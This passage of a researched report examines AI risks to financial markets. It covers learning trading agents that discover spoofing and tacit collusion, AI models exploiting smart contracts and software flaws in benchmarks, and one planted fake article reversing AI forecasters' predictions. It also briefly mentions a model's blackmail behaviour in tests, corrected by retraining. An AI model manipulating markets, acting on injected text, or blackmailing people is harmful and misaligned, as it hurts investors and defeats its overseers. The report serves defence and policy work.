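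The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) gave the views of its Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system. The committee was concerned that models might learn that market stress is profitable for the firms they serve. It also thought the models might exploit other firms' weaknesses in ways that trigger or amplify large moves in share or bond prices, according to News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*.

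A year later, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, the committee judged that firms had not yet used agents in ways that endangered the system, but warned that the risk could rise rapidly. In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June 2026, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. She asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop all trading if faulty models caused a meltdown. She also suggested exploring whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals.

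Breeden presented these as ideas to explore, not as new rules, but Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, described the speech as a potential shift because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. A market-wide switch would suit a sudden rush to sell. It would do little about collusion, which makes prices less accurate without causing an alarming move, and would be a drastic response to one agent that spoofs.

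The Bank's 2026 simulations have no published results yet. Its main project is a collaboration with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a plan to compare portfolio managers run by language models with managers that follow fixed rules, and to find out what makes their decisions more alike. The project page, dated June, lists the work as ongoing.

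Officials have continued to warn about the risk. In November, committee member Jonathan Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). For now, such warnings are better read as informed reasoning than as findings from the Bank's own tests.

### From simulations to real markets

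All these experiments used markets far simpler than real ones. Dou and colleagues' main simulations had two speculators and an asset that expired every round. Anand and colleagues' Q-learning programs trained for 500,000 rounds, which no trader could afford to do with real money. But Dou and colleagues note that hedge funds often train trading programs in simulated markets first, so a program could learn manipulation there and then use it on a real exchange.

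Whether the manipulation was still profitable would depend on how real traders react. Nandi and colleagues examined one day of trading in five US shares in 2012 and found that the link between order-book imbalance and the next price move was more than ten times as strong for some shares as for others.

Real markets also have defences that the simulations left out. Brokers limit how much a client can trade, exchanges and regulators search for suspicious patterns, and people can stop trusting signals that cost them money. Limited capital would stop some agents too. Byrd's spoofing agent occasionally suffered catastrophic losses, probably because other traders accepted its fake orders. A real firm might have shut it down after the first such loss.

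Agents also don't seem to do much trading yet. In November 2026, traders told St. Clair (2026), for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. They have an interest in believing this, but it agrees with Breeden's account. Narrower uses of learning programs have begun, though. Dou and colleagues mention that the US regulator approved a Nasdaq order type that relies on reinforcement learning.

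The absence of a known crisis is reassuring evidence against sudden crashes, because people would notice them. It is weaker evidence against spoofing, which Sarao did for years without being caught, and weaker still against collusion, which might appear only as slightly worse prices. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on language-model traders, found no studies of how large numbers of agents affect a market, and treats simulations mainly as a source of hypotheses.

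### Why intent is hard to apply to a learning agent

US law defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Official guidance adds that reckless trading doesn't count as spoofing. This intent test works reasonably well for people. Sarao's custom software, for example, is strong evidence that he never meant his orders to go through.

A Q-learning program has only a table of estimated profits. It cancels orders because cancelling has been profitable, and nothing in the table represents a plan to deceive anyone. Its owner may have wanted only profit. Byrd therefore thinks that accidental spoofing by an agent may not break the current rule, although it costs other traders as much as deliberate spoofing does.

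The law on collusion has a similar gap. According to Dou and colleagues, enforcers look for explicit communication or evidence of shared intent. Programs can collude without communicating, either through punishment or through a learning error that doesn't even require them to respond to one another.

A court could look at the owner's intent instead. That would work if a firm saw warnings that its agent was spoofing and left it running, but it would also give firms a reason not to look for warnings. A language model's written reasoning may not settle the question of intent, because it may not be what produced the order.

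Byrd suggests that regulators recommend or require that firms use detectors of harmful conduct as a good-faith effort. Regulators could then judge whether a firm had tested and supervised its agent, without deciding what the agent intended. They would still have to decide how much testing is enough. Honest market makers constantly cancel orders, so they would need protection from false alarms.

### What a good test would measure

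A good test gives the agent an ordinary goal, such as making a profit or buying shares cheaply, without mentioning manipulation. The agent should be able to take every action it could take in a real account, including cancelling orders. Manipulation and destabilisation require different measurements.

| Harm | What to measure | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Share of sessions with a misleading sequence of orders | The agent's profit when others react to its visible orders and when they ignore them |
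| Collusion | How far the agents' profits rise above the competitive level | Their behaviour before and after the tester makes one of them trade aggressively |
| Herding | Share of agents that sell at the same time | The same number of agents built on different models |

Nandi and colleagues use the comparison to test for spoofing. They run an agent in two markets with the same random events, but prices respond to its visible orders in only one. If most of the agent's profit disappears in the market where prices don't respond, it was earning that profit by influencing other traders. This is a reason to examine its orders, but it doesn't prove manipulation, because a large honest order can also move prices.

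For collusion, Dou and colleagues use

collusion = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

The result is 0 under full competition and 1 if the agents earn as much as a perfect cartel. In the example with two speculators, a profit of $17,500 each would give 0.75. Testers should also vary the amount of random trading. If collusion falls as random trading increases, the agents are probably using punishment. If collusion rises, a learning error is more likely.

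An agent that never trades will never manipulate a market, so the test also has to record how well the agent does its job. In Nandi and colleagues' experiment, automatic checks on orders stopped Sonnet 5.5 from trading with itself but also reduced its completed trades by about 15%. Testers need to repeat the test in markets the agent has not seen. If the agent keeps learning after deployment, they need to test it again then, because an agent that was honest at first can later learn that spoofing is profitable.

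## Assessing attacks on exchanges and on the news that moves prices

An attacker can also harm a market without trading on it, by disabling or breaking into an exchange, stealing from the exchanges and programs that hold cryptocurrency, or spreading false news that traders act on. So far AI has changed theft from automated trading contracts the most. The false headline that moved prices the most needed no AI. An AI-assisted break-in at the core of a stock exchange could do the most damage, but there is little evidence about this kind of attack.

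### Which parts of an exchange face the internet

The matching engine is the program at the centre of an exchange. It keeps the order book and pairs buyers with sellers. The public normally can't reach it. An investor sends an order over the internet to a broker, who checks it and passes it to the exchange over a private connection. After the trade, a clearing house stands between buyer and seller in case one of them fails to pay, and a settlement system moves the shares and the money. These systems also deal mostly with a short list of member firms.

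Other parts of an exchange, such as the public website, the page where listed companies publish announcements, and staff email, have to be reachable from the internet. An attacker who blocks access to these can stop trading without breaching the matching engine, as happened in New Zealand in 2020. AI adds little to that kind of attack, which depends more on traffic volume than on skill.

Reaching the matching engine is much harder. An attacker might have to get from an employee's laptop into a separate network, or tamper with software that a supplier delivers to the exchange. This requires exploiting a series of software flaws, and AI has become very good at finding them.

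A cryptocurrency exchange takes orders directly from the public at all hours and usually holds its customers' coins itself, so a break-in can quickly lead to theft.

### The race between patches and attacks

When a researcher finds a serious flaw in widely used software, the maker often gets up to 90 days to prepare a corrected version, called a patch, before anyone publishes the details. The patch also helps attackers, because comparing it with the old version reveals where the flaw was. Building a working attack from that used to take skilled people a long time. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, warned in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that the newest AI models cut the time defenders have from weeks to hours.

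Suppose a clearing house tests every patch for five days before installing it. If attackers need three weeks to build an attack, it has 16 days to spare. If they need six hours, it is exposed for almost five days. It could skip the tests, but a faulty update can also stop the system. In July 2024 an update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and the ESRB cites estimates that this cost the 500 largest US companies more than $5 billion. The Bank of England has warned that more frequent upgrades could disrupt financial firms, according to Hedgeweek's *Bank of England warns AI could become a growing source*.

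Tests support the claim about speed. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models received 41 old flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, along with the patches. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turned 21 of them into attacks roughly equivalent to taking over a browser tab. No other model did this with any of the flaws using the same tools. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours, models from late 2025 completed an average of 34% of the 32 steps. The ESRB reports that the newest models can complete all of them.

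In May 2026 the FCA, which regulates British financial firms, joined the Bank of England and the Treasury in stating that current models already exceed what a skilled practitioner can do, at lower cost. In July the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) issued a formal warning in which it called such models a source of systemic risk and singled out payment and settlement systems, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). The ESRB is concerned that a market that loses its clearing house may have no alternative, whereas a bank's customers can move to another bank.

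*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a note from the International Monetary Fund, argues that the danger comes from how quickly and widely AI can find flaws, since the attack techniques are mostly familiar. Many institutions use the same software and cloud services, so one flaw can expose all of them at once.

An FCA review in September found that financial firms using AI were finding cyber flaws faster than they could fix them, according to MLex's *Financial firms struggle to address AI-discovered cyber flaws, UK FCA says* (2026). Better tools for finding flaws will therefore not help defenders much until they can also fix them faster.

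None of this shows how likely a successful attack on an exchange is. A simulated company network differs from an exchange's matching engine, which sits behind private connections, and the ESRB acknowledges that data on real-world use of these models is limited. The ESRB expects attackers to have the advantage in the short to medium term and defenders to have it in the long term. It assigns no probabilities to its three hypothetical scenarios. In the mildest, criminals attack smaller banks and cryptocurrency firms, which have relatively weak security and assets that are easy to move.

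### Stealing from exchanges and contracts that hold cryptocurrency

On about 21 February 2025, hackers stole approximately $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. They had already converted some of the coins and spread them across thousands of addresses when the FBI published *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) within a week of the theft. Bybit kept operating and covered the shortfall with loans from other exchanges, according to Coinspeaker's *FBI Confirms North Korean Hackers Behind Record $1.5 Billion Bybit Theft*. The loans protected Bybit's customers from the loss.

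The FBI's notice does not mention AI, so the theft is a useful and very high baseline for what a skilled state group can steal.

Much cryptocurrency is held in smart contracts, which are programs that carry out trades or loans automatically. They run on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Anyone can read the code of many of these contracts, and no employee has to approve a payment, so a mistake in the code can let a stranger withdraw other people's funds. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, a trading application, because its code rounded numbers in the wrong direction.

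Researchers can copy a blockchain onto a private computer and measure how much a model would steal, without touching real money. Xiao, Killian and colleagues did this in late 2025 in a project supported by Anthropic. They collected 405 smart contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025, and gave ten models up to eight attempts at each, with an hour per attempt. Together, the models broke into 207 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds, a little over a third of the amount stolen in the Bybit theft.

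Because the models might have read about some of the older thefts in training, the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that thieves had exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 together broke into 19 of them, worth up to $4.6 million. Two of the 19 accounted for 92% of the money, so the total depends heavily on which contracts were in the sample.

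#### Whether the search would pay

A thief doesn't know in advance which contracts have flaws, so Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on every contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, which would have left a profit of $218.

This profit is tiny, but it depends heavily on the cost of running the model. Over four generations of Claude, the number of tokens needed for a successful attack fell by about 70%. If the cost of the whole search fell by as much, the profit from the same two flaws would be about $2,650. The saving might be smaller, because most of the money is spent on contracts where the model finds nothing.

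Competition would also reduce the profit. Four days after the models found one of the flaws, a real attacker found it independently and took about $1,000. The developer of the other contract did not answer the researchers' warning, and an anonymous volunteer rescued the money. Developers can use the same models to check a contract before they release it, but this does little to protect old contracts whose developers have disappeared.

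#### Newer models

Cheng and colleagues updated the test in May 2026 with 12 contracts that thieves had exploited since January. Mythos Preview broke into all 12 and took $35 million in simulated funds, about $15 million more than the next best model. This total isn't directly comparable to the $4.6 million from 2025 because the contracts were different and held different amounts.

Comparisons between models on the same 12 contracts are fairer. Cheng and colleagues calculate that the amount Anthropic's models could take has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. That pace can't continue for long on this test, because a model can't take more than the contracts hold. Cheng and colleagues also expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, a period that began in November 2026.

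The simulated thefts in the 2025 test were easier than real ones in one respect, because each agent started with a million units of the blockchain's currency, which a real thief might have to borrow. The test also excluded thefts that relied on deceiving people or stealing account keys, so it is a poor guide to how much AI would help someone attack the exchanges themselves.

A theft the size of Bybit's would justify almost any amount of skilled work, with or without AI. AI makes a bigger difference to small targets. Few specialists would spend a day on a contract that holds $2,000, but a model can check it for about a dollar.

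### Two false reports that moved prices

On 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside a building spread on Twitter with the claim that it showed an explosion at the Pentagon. Michigan Public's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon* (2023) reports that experts thought AI had probably generated it. The accounts that shared it included a fake Bloomberg News account with a paid blue check mark and the real account of RT, a Russian state broadcaster. An investigator soon noted that a fence in the picture blended into the crowd barriers, and that nobody else had posted anything from the scene. The Pentagon's security agency and the local fire department denied the story.

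The S&P 500 dipped for about ten minutes, falling to 0.29% below its previous close, according to Deccan Herald's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral*. One market analyst thought trading programs had picked up the story, but noted how small the fall was for such alarming news. The fact-checking site Snopes says only that the picture may have caused the dip.

The false headline of 7 April 2025 had a much larger effect. Shares had been falling since President Trump announced sweeping tariffs five days earlier. That morning an interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, one of his economic advisers, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied only that the president would decide. Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025) traces what followed:

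- At about 10:11 a.m. an account on X with some 1,100 followers posted that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.
- About two minutes later an account with more than 850,000 followers repeated it.
- The television network CNBC put the claim in an on-screen banner, and the news agency Reuters then published it, citing CNBC.

The total value of US shares swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18. The S&P 500 rose by nearly 6% in those ten minutes, according to The Journal, then lost the gain when the White House called the report of a tariff pause fake. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) describes an 8% swing in about half an hour. The index ended the day down 0.2%.

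Those ten minutes begin before the first post that reporters found, and the account that posted it said the news came from "trading desks", so the claim may already have been circulating. Axios attributes the headline to someone's misreading of the interview, so this may not have been an attack. It still gives some idea of what a deliberate attack could do.

The 2025 rise was roughly 20 times as large as the 2023 dip and six times as large as the fall after the false Associated Press post of 2013. The tariff headline behind the 2025 rise was believable, investors badly wanted it to be true, and news organisations that traders trust repeated it. An image generator provides none of these things, and the quality of the fake can't explain the larger move, since anyone could have typed the headline.

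#### Forged documents and AI readers

AI may be more useful for a fraud that needs a lot of paperwork. Christopher Woolcott, who held shares worth nearly £70,000 in the oil company Touchstone Exploration, invented a £154 million takeover bid for it, hoping to double the value of his shares. He forged financial documents and created false identities with guidance from ChatGPT, according to Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026). He has pleaded guilty to four counts of fraud and forgery. The FCA's *Man pleads guilty to fraud and forgery offences* describes what he stood to gain "had the fake takeover bid been announced", which suggests that the forgeries did not get the story to the market.

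A newer weakness is that AI systems also read the news. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) added one invented article to an archive of real news that AI systems searched before forecasting share prices, elections and other events. When a simple system's original forecast disagreed with the invented article, reading the article reversed the forecast 74% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. A genuine article in the same position changed forecasts a third as often.

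Systems that searched more were more likely to find the false article. On questions about shares, a simple system that searched once found it in 17% of runs, while reconstructions of two leading forecasting systems, which search many times, found it in about 90%. The reconstructions reversed 33% and 41% of the forecasts that had disagreed with the article. The simple system also reversed 33%, even though it found the article far less often, so ordinary variation between runs may account for some of the reversals.

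Filtering out suspicious articles removes genuine news too, because the models can't reliably identify the false ones. When asked, they also labelled nearly half of the genuine news as fabricated. The strongest combination of defences stopped small attacks but discarded 39% of the genuine articles.

A changed forecast does not move a price until somebody trades on it. Trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for research, according to Breeden, so a person will often decide whether to trade. But that person may see only the forecast, not the article behind it. If firms let these systems trade directly, a false story might move prices without first fooling a journalist.

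### What circuit breakers and price limits stop

US markets restrict trading automatically in two ways. Market-wide circuit breakers stop all share trading when the S&P 500 falls too far below the previous day's close. Single-stock limits block trades too far above or below a share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The table combines thresholds from the SEC's guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* and the *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) of the LULD Plan Operating Committee, which runs the single-stock limits.

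| What the rule covers | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole market | S&P 500 down 7% or 13% | 15-minute halt, only before 3:25 p.m. |
| Whole market | S&P 500 down 20% | No more trading that day |
| Shares of large companies and heavily traded funds, above $3 | 5% up or down | Five-minute pause |
| Other shares above $3 | 10% up or down | Five-minute pause |
| Shares from $0.75 to $3 | 20% up or down | Five-minute pause |
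| Shares below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | Five-minute pause |

For a large company whose shares have averaged $25, the price limits are $23.75 and $26.25. The allowed distance from the average doubles in the last 25 minutes of the day for large companies and for shares at or below $3. Pauses are routine, with 10,763 in 2025, or about 43 per trading day.

The single-stock limits would have prevented most of the trades at absurd prices in the 2010 flash crash, when some shares sold for a penny. They are less effective against false news, because a pause lasts only five minutes and trading can resume while the story is still spreading. CNBC took up to 20 minutes to correct the tariff story on air, according to PolitiFact.

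The market-wide circuit breakers would not have halted trading after either false report. The 2023 dip was far too small, and no rise can trigger them. They also measure declines from the previous close, not from the latest peak. Suppose the index closed at 5,000, so the first threshold is 4,650. If false good news lifts it to 5,200 and the denial sends it down to 4,700, it has fallen almost 10% in minutes without triggering a halt.

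Protection against sharp price moves is weaker at night. The SEC has allowed some exchanges to trade 23 hours a day. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approves overnight price limits that are due to start on 6 December 2026. For most shares, the limits are 20% above and below recent prices, and reaching one does not automatically pause trading. With fewer traders awake, a false story could move prices further before anyone corrects it.

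A halt contains a price move, but it can't repair a disabled exchange or return stolen coins. An attacker who wants to stop trading might even count a halt as a success. The single-stock limits also depend on two data processors that calculate them for the whole US market, so a serious attack on those processors could weaken the protection. These rules don't cover cryptocurrency exchanges.

### Comparing the routes

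The table gives a rough judgement of each route, based on the cases and tests above.

| Route | Skill needed | Likely loss | Recovery | What AI adds so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an exchange's public services | Low | Days of halted trading, no theft | Days | Little |
| Breaking into matching, clearing or settlement | Very high | Potentially the largest, but no case to measure | Unknown; may be slow because substitutes are few | Faster discovery of flaws; effect on real attacks unproven |
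| Theft from a cryptocurrency exchange | High | Up to $1.5 billion in one known case | Trading can continue; the coins may never return | Probably some help; not measured |
| Theft from smart contracts | Formerly specialist, now falling | From about $1,000 to over $100 million | Often none | A large reduction in skill and cost |
| False news | Low, but needs luck or a trusted source | Large price swings; real losses for those who trade during them | Minutes to hours | Little for a headline; more for forged documents and against AI readers |

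Smart contracts are the clearest case because a model can carry out the whole theft by itself. It can read the code, test an attack on a private copy and collect the money without persuading anyone. With false news, a model can write the story but can't make Reuters repeat it. At a stock exchange, a thief who got into the matching engine would still have to turn that access into money through brokers and banks, which can block or reverse payments.

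However, the smart contracts in the 2026 test held tens of millions of dollars, while a clearing house can guarantee trades worth far more. A small increase in the chance of a successful attack on a clearing house could matter more than a large increase in thefts from smart contracts. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of that chance, with or without AI.

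## Finding which weaknesses set the limit and what to repair first

A model can empty a smart contract only if the code contains a mistake, and a hacked news account can move share prices only if traders believe its posts. Examples like these support the common claim that AI-run attacks are only as easy as existing weaknesses make them. If so, repairing those weaknesses reduces the harm however capable the models become.

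The claim can hardly be wrong if it only means that attacks exploit weaknesses, because every attack does. A testable version is that AI attackers mostly use weaknesses that people already knew about and could have repaired. Evidence from recent break-ins largely supports this version, but AI also finds flaws that nobody had time to look for, and some of the most important weaknesses are in people.

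### What each harm depends on

| Weakness | Harm that needs it | Who could repair it | Cost of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched software | Extortion; break-ins at exchanges | Software makers write the patch, and owners or hosting companies install it | Low for current software; high for old systems that a patch might break |
| Accounts without a second login check | Extortion; false news from hijacked accounts | Account holders and the services they use | Low, with some inconvenience |
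| Stored secrets and leaked personal data | Extortion; harassment | Whoever holds the data | Low for deleting old records; nobody can recall a leaked copy |
| Cheap fake accounts | Manipulation; false news | Social media platforms | Fewer sign-ups and less privacy |
| Trading on unverified headlines | Market attacks | Trading firms and news agencies | Slower trades |

The people who could make a repair often don't bear the loss. Vastaamo's patients, for example, could not change the password on the clinic's database. A trading firm that waits for a second source before acting on a headline may lose money to a faster rival whenever the headline is true, so it has a reason not to wait, even if the market would be safer with every firm waiting.

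### Known flaws and missing login checks

In 44% of the break-ins that the security firm Rapid7 investigated in 2025, attackers used a valid account without a second login check, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. They exploited a software flaw in another 25%. Rapid7 concluded that most successful intrusions still start from known, preventable conditions, which attackers now find faster.

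Highly automated attackers follow the same pattern. JadePuffer's agent, for example, entered through a known flaw. In November 2026 Google described an AI system that compared website software before and after each security fix, worked out what the fix had repaired, and attacked sites still running the old version. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that no person approved the attacks, and that they were the first Google had seen in which attackers used AI to find flaws and break in without a human in the loop. Sites that installed the fixes promptly were protected.

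Google saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The number of flaws exploited each month still rose, from 10.6 in 2025 to 17.6 in 2026. Google's researchers think most of the growth came from flaws that were already public, possibly because AI makes patches quicker to analyse.

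These figures probably overstate how well the claim holds, because investigators can recognise a known flaw more easily than an unknown one. A careful attacker may also leave no trace of exploiting either.

### Flaws that nobody had looked for

A study of browser extensions by Carlini and colleagues shows that AI can find flaws in software too obscure for people to check. Each extension had fewer than 1,000 users, so even an honest researcher would have got little credit or pay for studying it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code of 200 extensions and wrote reports flagging 54 of them. The researchers had to confirm the flaws by hand, and found that 19 extensions had real ones.

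The model cost $270 to run, or $90 for each of the three severe flaws. Checking the reports by hand probably cost more. If each of the 54 reports took an hour to check at $50, an invented figure, the total would be $2,970, or $990 per severe flaw. To break even on a flaw in an extension with 1,000 users, an attacker would then have to make about $1 per user. If a model could do the checking for almost nothing, 9 cents per user would be enough. Models could not do this in early 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview's working attacks on Chrome suggest that they now can.

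Getting the flaws repaired was harder than finding them. One extension fetched its settings from a web address whose registration had lapsed. A stranger could have bought the address and changed what the extension's users saw on other websites, including their bank's. The researchers contacted the developers, but only one replied and fixed the extension. A better model would find more flaws, but it wouldn't get more developers to reply. The company that runs the extension store may have to remove abandoned extensions.

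AI therefore gives attackers more flaws they could use, but they have exploited few of the known ones. The security firm VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws that people had discovered with AI, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. That is about the same as the rate for all flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. VulnCheck's researcher Patrick Garrity thinks AI is more likely to help defenders for now. But his count includes only reported flaws, so it misses any that criminals found and kept to themselves.

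### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. In 2024 one of its developers noticed that a request that ran out of memory at the wrong moment could leave half-built data behind, which PHP might later treat as complete. Nobody knew how to exploit this. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking third-party add-ons, and work on one stalled repeatedly. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay a "structural failure" of decision-making and resources. The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

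On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif, using an OpenAI model, reported that a stranger could exploit the problem to run commands on a server without a password. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. When two teams find the same flaw at once, another team with similar tools may soon find it too. The developers made the repair their top priority and eventually worked around the clock, including weekends. They also had to fix a second, related flaw.

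The race between repair and attack then went as follows:

- **17 October:** Someone tried to exploit the flaws on a decoy server run by Amazon. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that nobody knows how the attacker had learned of them.
- **20 October:** The flaws' reference numbers leaked, and the PHP project brought its release forward by a day. Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake, according to Fastly's *PHP2Shell*.
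- **21 October:** The PHP project released the patches. The internet company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks within 45 minutes and hundreds of thousands within two hours.
- **26 October:** Attacks had worked on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no sign of widespread success.
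- **Mid-November:** After millions of attempts, there were only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*.

Fast patching can't be the main reason for this outcome. Almost a week after the release, 32.5 million PHP services still reported a vulnerable version and only 11.2 million a fixed one, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Some suppliers repair PHP without changing its version number, so the first figure overstates how many services were vulnerable, but the gap is very large. A more important obstacle was that an attacker needs to know how the target's copy of PHP arranges its memory, which is hard to discover from outside without crashing the program.

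A capable model can overcome that obstacle. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* describes a test in which five models received a working attack and had to adapt it to a realistic website. Two closed models, which people can use only through their developers' services, succeeded, one in about three and a half hours and the other in about six. Three open models, which anyone can download, failed. The test covered only one target and gave each model one attempt, so it is weak evidence of how often either kind would succeed.

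Some experts now think the threat was overblown, and *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asks whether the industry overreacted. London's Metropolitan Police and Dutch government services had taken websites offline as a precaution. That was inconvenient, but on 21 October nobody could be sure how long attackers would take to solve the memory problem. The precaution looks excessive mainly because they turned out to be slow.

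The confirmed break-ins also depended on an avoidable mistake. Attackers took over 25 servers by combining the PHP flaws with another known flaw in Palo Alto Networks firewalls. They reached the firewalls through a management page that, according to the security firm Dream, "should never have been exposed to the internet" (quoted in TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers*, 2026).

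The easiest repairs were those that one company could make for many others. OVHcloud's *php2shell* describes how the French hosting company protected more than 6 million websites on 5,000 servers, writing its own fix for eight old versions that had no official one. The owners of those sites did not have to do anything. A small business that runs its own server has no one to do this for it. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a related flaw reopened the attack path in November, so more work was needed after the first patch.

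The PHP case only partly fits the claim. The weakness was more than a decade old, and PHP's maintainers had known about part of it for two years. They had left it unfixed because nobody could exploit it, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026). Now that models can turn such weaknesses into attacks, not knowing how to exploit one is no longer a good reason to postpone repairing it.

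### Attention, shame and trust

One software patch can protect millions of machines because every copy of the program has the same flaw. People have no shared code to correct, so a warning about blackmail has to reach each person separately, and it may arrive after the threat.

Shame is an especially hard weakness to repair because it depends on other people. A clinic can encrypt its records, but once a blackmailer has a copy, the patient can't change the diagnosis as they would a stolen password, and their fear depends on how relatives and employers would react.

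People have limited attention and sometimes need to give it to strangers. A journalist facing thousands of hostile messages could close their inbox, but would then miss the reader with a real story. Even if a platform deletes the accounts after a week, the journalist has already lost that time.

Trust is difficult to reduce without losing its benefits, and training people to spot fakes has limits. Gadget's *AI hacking has crossed over* reports Check Point findings that highly trained reviewers recognised only about 41% of AI-made faces, when random guessing would have caught about half. Limiting what one deceived person can do usually works better, for example by requiring two employees to approve a large payment.

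Publishers can also mark genuine material. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) considers this more practical than detecting fakes and suggests that governments start with their own content. A digital signature would let a newsroom check that a statement came from the White House. Few cameras and websites support signatures yet, so a missing one is weak evidence that material is fake. A signature also wouldn't have stopped the false tariff headline of 2025, which seems to have come from a misreading of a real interview.

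### Resilience or safer models

If some weaknesses will always remain, a defender also has to prepare to limit the damage from successful attacks and recover from them. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls this resilience, describes it as the most neglected defence against AI risks, and argues that it must become central. For example, tested backups help a company recover from ransomware, and circuit breakers help limit the damage when a market falls suddenly.

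Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when a criminal has one. They still include alignment, or training models to act as people intend, as one defence among many. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) had already proposed resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks and warned that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence could make things worse.

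The opposing view is that society repairs itself too slowly, so we must rely more on limits on access to models and on better training. The PHP case partly supports this view. The fix took two years, and about 73% of PHP installations were running versions the project no longer supported. A developer can change a closed model for every user at once, which also protects people who never install a patch. Even strong defences may not hold against the best models. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a hardened practice network belonging to the UK's AI Security Institute.

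Hacktron makes a related argument for controlling access. It says almost all recent high-profile attack methods came from researchers using leading closed models, whose developers vet and monitor access for this kind of work. It had not seen comparable complete attacks from open models.

The effect on misuse depends largely on how long that difference lasts. Rescorla puts the historical lag of the best Chinese models, which include the leading open ones, at about six months to a year. With a lag that short, access limits would delay criminals but not stop them. Six months is enough time for a hosting company to repair millions of websites, but probably not for a hospital to replace equipment that no one can patch. The delay helps most where somebody is ready to use it, which favours spending on repair and resilience now.

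The case for training is stronger for misaligned action. A company that deploys an email agent wants it to behave well and won't try to remove its safeguards. Retraining nearly eliminated Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour in the blackmail and related tests, and no backup or patch would have changed the model's tendency to misbehave.

### Which defence reduces which harm

The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has tested these defences against each other.

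| Defence | Extortion | Manipulation | Market attacks | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching and login checks | Large reduction | Small, mainly fewer hijacked accounts | Large for break-ins, none for spoofing | Software that no one maintains |
| Limits on agents' permissions | Large for a company's own agents | Some | Large for a firm's own trading agents | Attackers choose their own permissions |
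| Proof of personhood | Small | Large for cheap swarms | Some, through fewer fake news accounts | Real people can rent out their accounts |
| Agent identification and operator liability | Some | Some | Large for registered traders | Criminals can hide |
| Support for victims | Large | Some, for targets of harassment | Small | Often comes after the threat |
| Safeguards in models | Large for misaligned action, some for misuse | Some | Some | Open models |

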